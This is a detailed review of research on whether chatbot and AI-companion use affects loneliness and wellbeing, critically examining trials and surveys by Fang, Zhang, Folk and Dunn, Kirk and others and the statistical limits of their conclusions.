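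The second finding is a correlation, as it would be in a survey. Someone who has a miserable third week may talk to ChatGPT for an hour a day because of it, and she will also score worse in week four. Her assignment to text or voice doesn't help separate cause from effect here, and adjusting for her loneliness in week zero doesn't account for the miserable week. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's joint summary, *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, describes the links with extended daily use as correlations that are "not causal".

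The trial had two advantages over an ordinary survey for studying chatbot use that people chose for themselves. Everyone used the same product for the same four weeks, and the researchers had their messages. But these advantages don't show why some people talked for longer than others.

The same limit applies to anything else that participants bring to a trial or choose during it. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* had a control group, but six of its seven hypotheses concerned only people in the chatbot group, for example whether those who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported greater effects on their social lives. Random assignment to the chatbot cannot show that seeing it as humanlike caused those effects. Participants who don't follow their instructions cause a similar problem. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, about 19 per cent of those who finished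 in the two-week group did not fully abstain from AI. If they were left out, that group would contain only people with the willpower or free time to abstain, while the comparison group had a much easier task. The safest analysis therefore keeps everyone in their assigned group.

To measure how the amount of chatbot use affects scores, researchers have to randomize the amount. They could assign some people ten minutes a day and others an hour. Or they could send daily reminders to a random half of users and compare the two halves, regardless of how much each person then uses the chatbot. If reminders raised average use by ten minutes a day and average loneliness by 0.02 points, the estimated effect would be 0.002 points per daily minute. This assumes that reminders affect loneliness only through chatbot use. The estimate also applies only to people who respond to reminders, not to a lonely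 user who ignores them because she already talks to the chatbot all evening.

### The need for a group without the chatbot

All nine groups in the trial by Fang and colleagues used ChatGPT. A comparison between two of them can show whether voice is worse than text, but not whether either is worse than no chatbot. Let m be the change in loneliness that would have happened over the month anyway, u the effect that all versions share, and v and t the extra effects of voice and text:

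change with voice = m + u + v

change with text = m + u + t

difference = v − t

The shared effect u cancels out when the groups are compared. If every version made people lonelier by 0.2 points, the trial would find no significant differences between the nine groups. The rise in scores over the month doesn't isolate u either, because it also includes m, the change from other causes. Exams, holidays, the weather and answering the same questions again can all change scores over four weeks. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that, without a group of non-users, outside factors could account for such changes.

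To estimate the full effect of using ChatGPT by text, a study can subtract the change in scores in a group without the chatbot from the change in the group that uses it by text. The result still depends on what the group without the chatbot does with its time.

Non-users are also becoming hard to find, and those who remain may differ from the people researchers are worried about. A trial that gives newcomers a chatbot measures the effect of starting to use it, which may be small in the first month even if years of use do harm. As Zhao and colleagues point out, researchers can instead ask existing users to stop. This creates a group without the chatbot from people who had already made it part of their lives, although stopping may not reverse the effects of starting.

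## What do surveys of companion-app users and other adults show over time?

The trials described so far lasted only weeks. Most evidence on longer use comes from surveys of people who chose how much to talk to a chatbot. Two projects followed adults for about a year. One recruited users of the companion app Character.AI, and the other recruited adults in four countries, most of whom did not use chatbots socially. In both, the apparent harm depends heavily on which questions the researchers used.

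### Character.AI users in a single survey

The Character.AI project began with a survey of 1,131 American adults, which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in August 2026. Zhang and colleagues recruited the participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants had to have used the app for more than a month and talked to at least three of its characters, and half had used it for over a year. The survey therefore describes people who had reasons to keep using the app, and excludes anyone who tried it, felt worse and deleted it in the first week.

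Wellbeing was the average of the six thriving items, each answered from 1 to 7. To measure use, the researchers adapted a scale written for Facebook. Two of its seven items cover behaviour (how many chatbots the person can talk to about private matters and how long they chat each day). The other five cover attitudes and habits, such as being proud to tell people about using chatbots, feeling out of touch after time away from them, and being sorry if chatbots disappeared.

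Critics of the Facebook scale had objected that it mixes what people do with how they feel about it, so the researchers compared a single-factor model with one that had separate factors for behaviour and attitude. The two-factor model fitted slightly better (comparative fit index 0.98 against 0.96, RMSEA 0.08 against 0.10). But the two factors correlated at 0.88, and the main results were the same either way, so the researchers kept a single "intensity" score.

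This settles whether behaviour and attitude need separate scores, but the attitude items also mix enthusiasm with need. Someone who is proud of using chatbots may be content with life, while feeling out of touch without them resembles an item from a dependence scale. Two users can therefore have the same intensity score, one because of enthusiasm and the other because of need.

Wellbeing was 0.27 points higher for each additional SD in intensity score. People who used the app for companionship had lower wellbeing than other users with the same intensity score. The researchers measured companionship use in three ways, and the table shows how the results differed. The paper describes its coefficients as standardised, but the intercepts of about 4.6 imply that wellbeing stayed on its 1-to-7 scale, so the figures are best read as points on that scale.

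| How the researchers identified companionship use | How common it was | Difference in wellbeing | Change in that difference per SD of intensity | Change in that difference per SD of self-disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen as the main purpose from a list | 11.8% of users | −0.48 | −0.31 | −0.38 |
| Mentioned in the user's own description of the relationship | 51.0% of users | −0.32 | 0.01 (not significant) | −0.11 (not significant) |
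| Share of donated chat sessions | 92.9% of donors had at least one | −0.27 per SD | −0.13 (not significant) | No estimate |

All three measures link companionship use to lower wellbeing. The standard deviation (SD) of the wellbeing score was about 1.3, judging by the spread of the items and their alpha, so the largest difference is about 0.36 SD. This difference shrank from −0.48 to −0.22 when the researchers included the number of friends and relatives a person could confide in and left intensity out of the model.

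There is weaker evidence that companionship use is worse when it is intense or when people disclose a lot. This pattern appears only among the roughly 130 people who chose companionship as their main purpose. Users who enjoyed both the stories and the company had to pick one, and those who picked company may have had the greatest unmet need for it. Among people who picked another purpose, 46.8 per cent still described their chatbot with words such as "friend" or "partner". When the companionship group includes everyone who used such words, intensity makes no difference to the gap.

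### Small social networks and a misleading announcement

People with smaller social networks were slightly more likely to choose companionship as their main purpose, by about three percentage points per standard deviation of network size. They also had much lower wellbeing, by about half a point per standard deviation, partly because the wellbeing score includes social items.

Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), the university's announcement of the study, reports that intense use among people with small networks went with poor wellbeing. The study's coefficients imply the opposite. In the relevant model, wellbeing rises by 0.25 points per SD of intensity and by 0.51 per SD of network size, with an interaction of −0.11. Each SD of intensity therefore goes with 0.36 points more wellbeing (0.25 + 0.11) for someone whose network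 is one SD below average, and 0.14 points more (0.25 − 0.11) for someone whose network is one SD above.

Isolated people who used the app intensely were about 0.15 points below average in wellbeing, while isolated people who used it lightly were about 0.87 points below. Zhang and colleagues interpret the interaction to mean that heavy chatbot use may weaken the benefits of human friendships. The interaction fits equally well with the idea that chatbots help most when people have few friends, and a single survey isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. The researchers also tested whether the link between companionship use and wellbeing differed for people with small networks, and found no meaningful difference.

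The announcement also quotes Diyi Yang, who leads the research group, as saying that "people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI". The survey had no earlier measurement for comparison, so it could not show whether anyone had become lonelier. The paper says that its data cannot establish causality.

### Who donated their conversations

Participants could donate their chat logs for an extra $20, and 237 did. The logs contained 4,664 sessions and 464,687 messages. Logs are useful because they do not depend on what people remember or how they like to describe themselves. But donors had to install a browser extension, and they could choose which conversations to share and could remove sensitive passages.

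Donors had lower wellbeing than other participants and were more willing to disclose personal matters to a chatbot. The regression table in the supplement by Zhang and colleagues shows that donors also used chatbots less intensely, but the supplement's text describes them as more intense users. If the table is right, the logs under-represent the heavy users whose conversations would be most informative. The positive link between intensity and wellbeing disappeared in the log analysis, where the coefficient was −0.08 with a 95 per cent interval from −0.27 to 0.12. The small sample or the unusual mix of people in it could explain this.

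The researchers tried to correct for this with a Heckman selection model. This model first estimates how likely each person is to take part, then adds a term to the main regression to account for unmeasured reasons for taking part that also affect the outcome. It works best with a variable that influences participation but is otherwise unrelated to wellbeing. Here the first step used time on the platform, gender, age and relationship status, all of which were also in the wellbeing regression. The correction therefore depended on assumptions about the distribution of the errors. The first step also left out intensity, self-disclosure and wellbeing, which were among the clearest differences between donors and non-donors.

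Language models summarised each session and then classified the summary. Human checkers agreed with 93 per cent of the classifications, but a correct label can still be hard to interpret. In one example under "emotional and social support", a user asks a wise being for the strength to carry on a legacy, which sounds more like a fantasy story than a request for help with real life.

### The follow-up a year later

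The follow-up began with 1,182 people. They met the same entry rules as the original 1,131 participants and gave almost identical average answers, so they probably include most of that group. An average of 362 days later, 439 of the 1,182 answered again. Zhang and colleagues repeated the questions on wellbeing and intensity, shortened the self-disclosure scale to three items, and added one question about time spent with other people in person.

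The clearest results concern chatbot use itself. Intense use of the app at baseline predicted intense use a year later (standardised coefficient 0.43) and later use for companionship (0.32), but continued use is not in itself harm.

For wellbeing, the researchers fitted two linked regressions:

later use = a × baseline use + other terms

later wellbeing = b × later use + c × baseline use + d × baseline wellbeing + other terms

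The direct link between baseline use and later wellbeing is c, and the indirect link is a × b. For intensity, the indirect link is 0.42 × −0.08, or about −0.03. All figures in the next table are in SD units.

| Type of use | Direct link from baseline use (c) | Link between later use and later wellbeing (b) | Indirect link (a × b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.08 | −0.03 |
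| Companionship, from survey options | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Companionship, from users' descriptions | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.06 | −0.02 |
| Self-disclosure | −0.04 (not significant) | −0.07 (not significant) | −0.02 |

The paper describes the indirect links as a pathway in which sustained use leads to lower wellbeing. But only the first step, from baseline use to use a year later, compares answers from different times. The second step links use and wellbeing measured in the same later survey. A job loss between the surveys could therefore have raised use and lowered wellbeing, and adjusting for baseline wellbeing wouldn't remove its effect.

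An indirect link of −0.03 means that someone one standard deviation above average in baseline intensity would score about 0.04 points lower on the 1-to-7 wellbeing scale than someone at the average. The direct link for intensity has a 95 per cent interval from −0.13 to 0.06, so the data are compatible with either a modest harm or a small benefit.

Adding the direct and indirect links shows how well baseline use predicted later wellbeing overall. For people who chose companionship as their main purpose, the sum is about −0.04. Random error in the baseline wellbeing score could account for about half of that. The 0.36 SD difference in the first survey amounts to a correlation of about −0.12, which, with a reliability of 0.8, would produce a false effect of about −0.02. Random error doesn't explain the sum for intensity, which is about −0.06, because intense users had higher wellbeing in the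 first survey and the error should have made the later link look more positive.

It is unclear why the sign for intensity changes. The first analysis compares users with one another, while the second compares people who started with the same wellbeing. Enthusiastic users may be happier in general, yet the wellbeing of those whose use stays high may decline slightly relative to others. People whose year went badly may also have kept using the app while others lost interest.

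The researchers checked the timing by simulating each person's use during the year as a weighted mix of the two measured values. The link with wellbeing stayed negative at every weighting, but it weakened as baseline use got more weight. That would happen if recent use did the most harm, but also if current unhappiness drove current use. The simulated values came from the same two surveys, so they can't show which explanation is right.

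### Does the app replace time with other people?

The follow-up's most specific claim is that the app lowers wellbeing by displacing time with other people. Users who used the app more intensely reported less time with others in person (−0.17), and people who spent more time with others in person had higher wellbeing (0.14). Multiplying the two coefficients gives an indirect link of about −0.02 between intensity of use and wellbeing.

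Every step here uses answers from the second survey. Displacement means a decrease in time with people, but the researchers measured that time only once, so they can't tell whether it fell. The regression for in-person time also didn't adjust for baseline wellbeing or baseline chatbot use. Someone who has spent most evenings alone since before chatbots existed would contribute to the −0.17 just as someone who stopped seeing friends because of the app would.

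The question is also hard to interpret because it counts time with co-workers and classmates along with friends and family. It covers the past week, and its top answer is "more than 3 hours per day". A shop assistant can reach that answer at work even if she no longer sees any friends. A man who starts working from home may drop several answer categories while his friendships stay the same. Asking about time with friends and family in both surveys would test displacement much better.

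### People who quit the app and people who left the study

Of the 439 people who returned, 108 had stopped using chatbots, and the researchers gave them zero for intensity, companionship and self-disclosure. This kept them in the analysis but changed what the scores mean. Current users answered the self-disclosure items on a scale from 1 to 7, with an average of 4.9. If the zeros were analyzed alongside those answers, about two-thirds of the variation in self-disclosure came from whether a person had quit. The zeros did not create the indirect link for self-disclosure, though, because it grew from −0.02 to −0.06 when the researchers left out the people who had quit.

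The second survey lost 63 per cent of the baseline group, mostly because about 60 per cent of the original participants were no longer active on Prolific. Of the roughly 480 people the researchers could still reach, more than nine in ten completed it. Still, people leave Prolific for reasons that may matter, such as a new job or a busier social life. Participants who used the app more intensely at baseline were also less likely to return, and their odds of returning fell by over a third for each additional SD of intensity.

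The Heckman correction is more convincing here than in the chat log analysis because it includes the number of tasks a person had previously completed on Prolific. That number strongly predicted who came back, with the odds of returning doubling for each standard deviation, and it has no obvious direct effect on wellbeing. It may have an indirect effect, since people who do many paid surveys at home may spend less time with others. The correction term was clearly related to in-person time (0.18) but hardly at all to wellbeing (−0.01), which suggests that dropout was a bigger problem for the displacement result than for the wellbeing result.

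### Two measures of loneliness in four countries

Folk and Dunn's *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* has a better design for studying whether chatbot use or loneliness comes first. It used four surveys, four months apart, of adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia. According to Hedrih, 2,149 people answered at least one survey and 979 answered all four. In each survey, only 26 to 30 per cent reported using chatbots socially, which included asking for advice on life decisions as well as seeking company.

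Participants reported their chatbot use over the past four months and how emotionally isolated from other people they had felt in that time. The questions therefore covered the whole year without gaps. The words "from other people" make it harder for a respondent to count a chatbot as company, which is an advantage over the usual loneliness items. The researchers measured social connection separately, with a broader and more stable scale.

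| Measure | Did a worse score predict more chatbot use later? | Did more chatbot use predict a worse score later? |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional isolation (one item) | Yes | Yes |
| Social connection (broader measure) | Yes | No significant link |

Both measures support the idea that lonely people turn to chatbots. Only the single item, in the first row, supports the idea that chatbots then make people lonelier; the second row gives no good evidence of it. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) ran under a headline saying that talking to a chatbot "will just make you lonelier", which reflects only the first row and treats that result as a causal effect.

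The two results may not conflict. Suppose the estimated effect were 0.05 on isolation and 0.03 on lack of connection, each with a margin of error of 0.04. The first would be statistically significant and the second would not, but the difference between them could easily be due to chance. To show that chatbots affect one outcome more than the other, researchers have to test the difference directly.

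Dunn's explanation, in an article from the Association for Psychological Science, is that emotional isolation changes more readily, whereas social connection is closer to a lasting view of oneself. She would not expect chatbot use to reshape someone's whole self-image. This is plausible, but Hedrih reports that social connection in the same study tended to be lower four months after a breakup. The broader measure can therefore detect the effect of a major event from one survey to the next, though it may still change too slowly to show the smaller effect of a chatbot.

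The single item may also suggest harm where there is none. Random error in the earlier loneliness score can create a false effect, and single items usually contain more random error than full scales. If chatbot use correlates 0.1 with loneliness but has no effect on it, a simple model would show a false effect of 0.04 when the item's reliability is 0.6, but only 0.01 when it is 0.9. With at least 3,400 pairs of consecutive surveys in the study, a coefficient of 0.04 reached significance and one of 0.01 did not. Random error alone could therefore produce the pattern in the table. It also distorts models that use only people's deviations from their usual level, although the numbers would differ.

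A third possibility is that the two measures cover different things, and chatbots affect only one. A man may see the same friends as before but feel that none of them understands him as readily as a chatbot that never interrupts. He would report more emotional isolation but the same levels of belonging and contact. This would be a real change in how he feels, though it might come from expecting more of his friends.

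The last possible explanation is chance. If researchers run two independent tests for harm, each with a 5 per cent risk of a false positive, the risk of at least one false positive is about 10 per cent. The risk is higher if they try several models or outcomes before settling on one. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

Researchers should rule out noise first, because it could explain the result even if chatbots had no effect, and it is easy to test. They could ask four or five questions about emotional isolation instead of one, and name their main outcome before collecting the data. If the effect remained about the same size with the more reliable score, noise would be an unlikely cause.

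## What happens to scores when people are assigned to use a chatbot?

Several teams have randomly assigned people to use different chatbots or to do something else, mostly for four weeks or less. The groups usually finished with similar scores on established scales of loneliness, mood and wellbeing. They differed more on questions about the chatbot itself, especially in how sad people felt when the conversations ended.

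### Two versions of the ChatGPT results

Fang and colleagues measured four outcomes in a four-week trial of nine ChatGPT conditions. They used the eight-item UCLA scale for loneliness and the six-item Lubben scale for contact with other people. They measured emotional dependence on the chatbot with nine items adapted from a questionnaire about dependence on another person, and problematic use with the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale.

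The 981 participants used ChatGPT for an average of only 5.3 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over the whole trial. Even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day.

Emotional dependence started at an average of 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. A person would get about this score by giving the lowest answer to five of the nine items and the next lowest to the other four, so the typical participant reported almost no dependence. This floor effect can hide small increases, because someone slightly attached to ChatGPT may give the same lowest answers as someone with no attachment. If 80 per cent of participants could become slightly more dependent without changing any answer, the average score would show only about a fifth of the increase.

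However, a floor effect doesn't hide large increases, because the scale extends well above 1.45. It also can't explain the results for loneliness, which started at 2.22 on a scale from 1 to 4.

Participants first answered the dependence items after using the chatbot for a week, so any dependence that developed in that week became part of their starting score. Adjusting for the starting score then removed it from the estimated effect.

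Fang and colleagues reported different results in two versions of their paper. In March 2025, they reported that voice chatbots seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, although this advantage shrank with heavy use. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence than open-ended ones. OpenAI wrote in its public summary that non-personal conversations "tended to increase emotional dependence, especially with heavy usage". In the revised version, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects of the assigned conditions, and consistently worse outcomes only among people who chose to use the chatbot more.

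The most likely reason for the change is that the two versions handled daily use differently. The March models adjusted for the time each person spent with ChatGPT, but the revised paper no longer lists that time among its control variables. Adjusting for it is risky because the assigned condition can affect how long people talk. For example, if an engaging voice leads people to talk longer, only the loneliest tenth of the text group might reach 15 minutes a day, while a third of the voice group might, with fairly typical levels of loneliness. A model that compares 15-minute users across the two groups would then find lonelier people in the text group, and voice would seem to protect people from loneliness even if it had no effect.

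Comparing whole groups as the researchers assigned them avoids this error, so the revised results are more trustworthy. They include one borderline finding, that personal conversations reduced emotional dependence (coefficient −0.09, p = 0.05). But the trial compared two voice modes with text, and two conversation types with open-ended conversation, on four outcomes. Across those 16 tests, chance alone would produce nearly one result this strong on average.

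Fang and colleagues found that both the chatbot and the participants behaved differently across the nine conditions, so the lack of detectable differences in the four scores doesn't mean that the conditions were too alike to matter. Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so the link with heavier use is a correlation. MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI study finds links between ChatGPT use and loneliness* reports Fang's warning against concluding that more use necessarily harms people.

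### Warm and cold chatbots in the UK trials

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes two trials with a total of 3,534 British adults. The researchers came mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI. In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

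The researchers varied how strongly the chatbot tried to form a relationship with the user. They did this by adding a steering vector, which is a set of numbers, to the internal activity of the language model Llama-3.1-70B as it processed text. At a strength of +1, the model joked, expressed simulated emotions, claimed to have had experiences and showed a personal interest in the user. At −1, it was cold and formal. The trials also used strengths of −0.5, 0 and +0.5.

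Steering the model made it hard for users to change the treatment they received. In simulated conversations, requests such as "act more like a tool" shifted the behaviour of models given ordinary written instructions by about four points on a ten-point scale, but shifted the steered model's behaviour by less than a quarter of a point.

Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned each person a type of topic (emotional and personal matters or UK policy) and a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. The table compares people who had the two warmer versions, which the researchers call relationship-seeking, with people who had the two colder ones. Differences are in points out of 100 unless the table gives them in standard deviations.

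| Measure | When participants answered | Warmer versions minus colder versions |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | After each conversation | +7.4 |
| Pleasantness of mood | Before and after each emotional conversation | +2.5 |
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | Weekly | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | Weekly | +6.0 |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend more than a tool | Weekly | +14.5 |
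| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | Start and end | +5.8 |
| Emotional health | Start and end | 0.00 SD (not significant) |
| Social health | Start and end | 0.04 SD (not significant) |

For the last two rows, the researchers combined 23 items from established scales (the UCLA and Lubben scales, the WHO-5 and a four-item version of the PHQ and GAD scales). Factor analysis suggested two dimensions, emotional health and social health. Emotional health covered wellbeing, depression, anxiety and some of the loneliness items. Social health covered loneliness and contact with other people.

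The estimates are precise. The 95 per cent intervals run from −0.05 to 0.05 SD for emotional health and from −0.02 to 0.10 SD for social health, where positive numbers mean better health with the warm chatbot. Using a warm chatbot instead of a cold one for a month is unlikely to have lowered average emotional health by more than 0.05 SD. A few users could still have been seriously harmed, even with an average this close to zero. And because everyone in this comparison had a chatbot, the result can't show whether either version was better or worse than having no chatbot.

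The social health factor combines loneliness with the number of people a person can turn to, so relief from loneliness could cancel out a loss of contact. The researchers also calculated the final scores with factor loadings from before the trial, which assumes that the items still meant the same thing to participants. That assumption is doubtful because people with the warmer versions saw the chatbot as more of a friend and may have counted it as company. This would make their social health look better than it was and could hide a small harm.

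### Sadness, and the chance to say goodbye

For the weekly question about sadness, participants rated their agreement with a single statement, "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Kirk and colleagues used it to measure separation distress, which is sadness or unease when contact with the chatbot ends. The average answer was below 50, the midpoint between strong disagreement and strong agreement, so the six-point difference doesn't mean that most users of warm chatbots were distressed.

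Attachment was strongest with the moderately warm version, at +0.5. The warmest version put some people off. The researchers estimated that the median language model released in 2025 was about as warm as their chatbot at +0.28, fairly close to the level where attachment peaked.

Separation distress also rose during the month in all groups, by an average of 1.9 points a week. Most of the rise came in the final week, when the statement had a different meaning, so it may not show growing attachment. The conversations were then finished for good, whereas in earlier weeks they were finished only until Monday. In a straight line fitted to four weekly averages, each extra point in the last week adds 0.3 to the weekly slope. A jump of 6.4 points in week four, after three weeks with no change, would therefore be enough to produce the whole reported rise. The difference between warm and cold chatbots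 is more reliable, since both groups faced the same ending.

Because people may not report their feelings accurately, the researchers also measured attachment through behaviour. At the end of the trial, they told participants that the servers would shut down, and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or leave at once. Pay was fixed, so participants who said goodbye spent extra time for no extra money. In the four-week trial, 44 per cent said goodbye. Their separation distress averaged 65.6, against 35.9 for those who left at once.

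A goodbye could also be politeness, so the single-session trial is a useful comparison. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after one session. Given that 44 per cent said goodbye after a month, this implies that about 28 per cent did so after one session. Politeness or curiosity may explain much of that 28 per cent. The higher rate after a month is consistent with attachment, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to one trial or the other.

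The goodbye test gives weaker evidence about warmth. People were most likely to say goodbye to moderately warm chatbots, but the rate was also raised for the coldest version, and the overall difference between warm and cold versions was not significant. At the coldest setting, 15.8 per cent of those who said goodbye felt more negative towards the chatbot afterwards, compared with 2.0 to 3.5 per cent at the other settings. Some of these people may have hoped for a friendlier last conversation. The test has an advantage over another questionnaire because it measures behaviour, but saying goodbye is not in itself a sign of harm.

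### When wanting rises and liking falls

Addiction researchers distinguish between liking, the pleasure of an experience, and wanting, the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but a person with an addiction may want a drug more and more while enjoying it less. Kirk and colleagues looked for the same pattern in their trial.

At first, participants rated the warmer chatbots 11 points more engaging than the colder ones. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to four points, partly because ratings of the colder versions had risen. For each person, the researchers fitted one trend to daily ratings of how likeable and engaging the chatbot was, as a measure of liking, and another to weekly answers about separation distress, as a measure of wanting. They then sorted people into four groups by whether each trend rose or fell.

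| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The researchers call the group with rising wanting and falling liking "decoupled dependency". To compare how common it was, they used a statistic from medicine called the number needed to harm. This is the number of people who must receive a treatment for one extra person to have a bad outcome:

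number needed to harm = 1 / (share affected with the treatment − share affected without it)

The number was 23 for warm versus cold chatbots, a difference of about 4.3 percentage points. It was 11, or about nine points, for people who discussed emotional topics with a warm chatbot compared with people who discussed politics with a cold one. The shares, estimated from the paper's odds ratios, are roughly 25 per cent against 21 per cent in the first comparison and 27 per cent against 18 per cent in the second.

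The second comparison has stronger statistical support (p = 0.002). The first has a p-value of 0.025 in a one-sided test, which can detect only an increase. An ordinary two-sided test would give about 0.05.

"Harm" is too strong a word for these results. About a fifth of the people with cold chatbots also fell into the dependency group, though few people are likely to become dependent on a chatbot designed to keep its distance. The main analysis used only the direction of each trend, so a slight fall in liking and a slight rise in sadness could place someone in the group. Liking falls as novelty wears off, and the end of the trial raised sadness in the last week. A participant who enjoyed the first few conversations, got a little bored and then felt sorry that the study was over would fit the pattern.

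Still, the pattern could be an early warning. Random assignment means that the warmer chatbots and the emotional conversations made it more common. If wanting without liking leads people to keep using a companion app that no longer does them any good, the app may take time from sleep or friends. Kirk and colleagues think this kind of displacement describes their results better than addiction does. To show that the pattern leads to harm, researchers would have to follow this group after the trial and check whether they used chatbots more than others, found it harder to stop, or lost sleep or contact with friends. People who want AI companionship in future need the same follow-up, because some of them may benefit from it.

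### A month of talking about personal problems

Scores on the established scales did differ in one randomised comparison. People assigned to discuss emotional and personal matters finished the four weeks with emotional health 0.06 SD lower than people assigned to discuss politics (95 per cent interval −0.11 to −0.01). This difference is very small. WHO-5 scores often have an SD of around 20 points, so 0.06 SD would be little more than one point out of 100, whereas researchers commonly treat a difference of ten points as meaningful.

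Kirk and colleagues also compared both groups with participants in the single-session trial, because comparing the groups only with each other couldn't show whether emotional conversations made people worse or political ones made them better. People who had a month of emotional conversations had almost the same emotional health as the single-session participants (a difference of 0.01 SD), while people who had a month of political conversations did better by 0.09 SD. The researchers suggest that people who talked about their problems may have missed a benefit they could have had from talking about something else.

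This reading is reasonable but uncertain, because nobody randomly assigned people to the single-session trial. The result for political conversations also probably contains a misprint. The paper gives an estimate of 0.09 with a 95 per cent interval of 0.08 to 0.25, but an interval from this kind of model should be centred on the estimate.

Another possible explanation is that participants answered the final questionnaire in the same session as their last conversation. Someone who has just spent ten minutes discussing a failing relationship may report more worry than someone who has just debated housing policy, even if their past two weeks were equally good. The difference of 0.06 SD could therefore partly reflect a passing mood. Repeating the questionnaire a few days later, on a day without a conversation, would show whether the difference lasted.

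### Relief on the day and scores weeks later

In studies that measure loneliness just before and after a conversation, people often report feeling less lonely after talking to a chatbot. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, summarises his team's experiments from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. Talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube videos or keeping a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. This seemed to be mainly because people felt heard. Over a week of daily use, each session relieved loneliness again, but the relief did not build up.

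By contrast, in the two-week trial by Li, Folk and colleagues, first-year students felt less lonely after texting a fellow student they hadn't known before, but texting a supportive chatbot helped no more than keeping a journal. De Freitas notes that the human pairs had first met briefly in person, and that it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. The meeting, and the chatbot's lack of memory if it had none, could have favoured the human partner. A fellow student may also become a friend or introduce someone to other people, which a stranger in a single online conversation is unlikely to do.

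The two results can both be correct because they concern different lengths of time. Suppose a conversation lowers a person's loneliness by 20 points out of 100 and the relief lasts an hour. A question asked straight afterwards will show the full 20-point drop. Averaged over 16 waking hours, the drop is 1.25 points, and the person's answer to an item such as "I lack companionship", which specifies no period, may not change at all. A new friend could change that answer no matter what time of day the person is asked.

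In one trial, Kirk and colleagues found that warm chatbots improved mood more than cold ones during conversations, but this benefit shrank over the month, and there was no detectable effect on emotional health at the end. They measured mood only in people who discussed emotional topics, so we can't tell from the mood data whether those conversations felt better or worse than political ones.

Short-term measures can also make chatbots look worse. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025) reports a trial with 2,302 people in the UK, some of whom talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships. Three-quarters of those who did later said they had followed its advice. The conversations lowered wellbeing temporarily, but two to three weeks later wellbeing did not differ from the control group's. If the trial had measured wellbeing only on the day, researchers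 might have concluded that the advice was harmful.

The Replika trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, measured both momentary and general loneliness. It assigned 183 people to either use a companion chatbot or play text-based word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The trial found no significant effect of the chatbot on social health or relationships, but with so few people, it could have missed an effect large enough to matter.

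### What the null results can rule out

A null result on a loneliness or wellbeing scale has at least three possible explanations. The chatbot may have done no harm, people may not have used it enough, or the scale may not respond to the kind of harm it caused. More than one may apply to the same trial.

Some evidence suggests that the scales' limitations don't fully explain these results. Within two weeks, the UCLA scale detected a benefit from texting a fellow student. The emotional health factor in the UK trial detected a difference of 0.06 SD between topics, so it could probably have detected a similar difference between warm and cold chatbots. Longer trials of chatbots designed to help people have also found changes in scores. De Freitas cites a six-week study in which a wellness chatbot improved students' wellbeing compared with students who didn't receive it. ReachMD's *Conversational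 AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) describes a 12-week trial in which distressed university students had lower anxiety scores at the end with a conversational AI than with face-to-face group therapy.

Most of these examples are improvements, and distressed students have more room to improve than the general public. The examples don't show that the same scales would detect a slow loss of friends. The UK trial offers no similar evidence that its social health factor can detect change, because none of the reported differences between assigned groups on that factor was significant.

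Researchers could test the scales by adding a benchmark group to each trial. In a trial of a companion app, one group could text another person every day, as in the study by Li and colleagues. If that group's scores changed and the app group's did not, an insensitive scale would be an unlikely explanation. Researchers can't deliberately isolate people to test whether a scale detects harm, but they can check whether scores change among participants who go through a breakup or lose a close friend during the trial. If those scores barely change, the scale would be useless for detecting subtler harm from a chatbot.

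To support the conclusion that a chatbot does no harm on average, a trial has to do more than find no significant difference. Its margin of error must be small enough to exclude any harm worth worrying about. For two equal groups, with an adjustment for starting scores, the margin in SD units is approximately:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(1 − r²) × √(2 / n)

Here n is the number of people in each group and r is the correlation between starting and final scores. If r is 0.8, a trial with 91 people per group, about the size of the Replika trial, has a margin of 0.17 SD, so an estimate of zero would be compatible with a small benefit or a small harm. With 1,100 people per group, the margin falls to 0.05 SD. Researchers should decide before the trial how much harm would matter. If they chose 0.1 SD, the UK trial would rule out that much average harm to emotional or social health from warm chatbots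 compared with cold ones, provided the items kept their meaning. It can't rule out that much harm from using a chatbot compared with not using one, because it didn't randomize whether people used a chatbot.

Low exposure is the hardest explanation to dismiss. Participants in the UK trial spent roughly two to three hours in their main conversations over four weeks, about the same as in the ChatGPT trial. The Replika trial required at least three and a half hours. Someone who talks to a companion app for an hour every evening would reach these totals within a week. A third of the UK participants had also used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the year before the trial, so it may have added little to their existing use.

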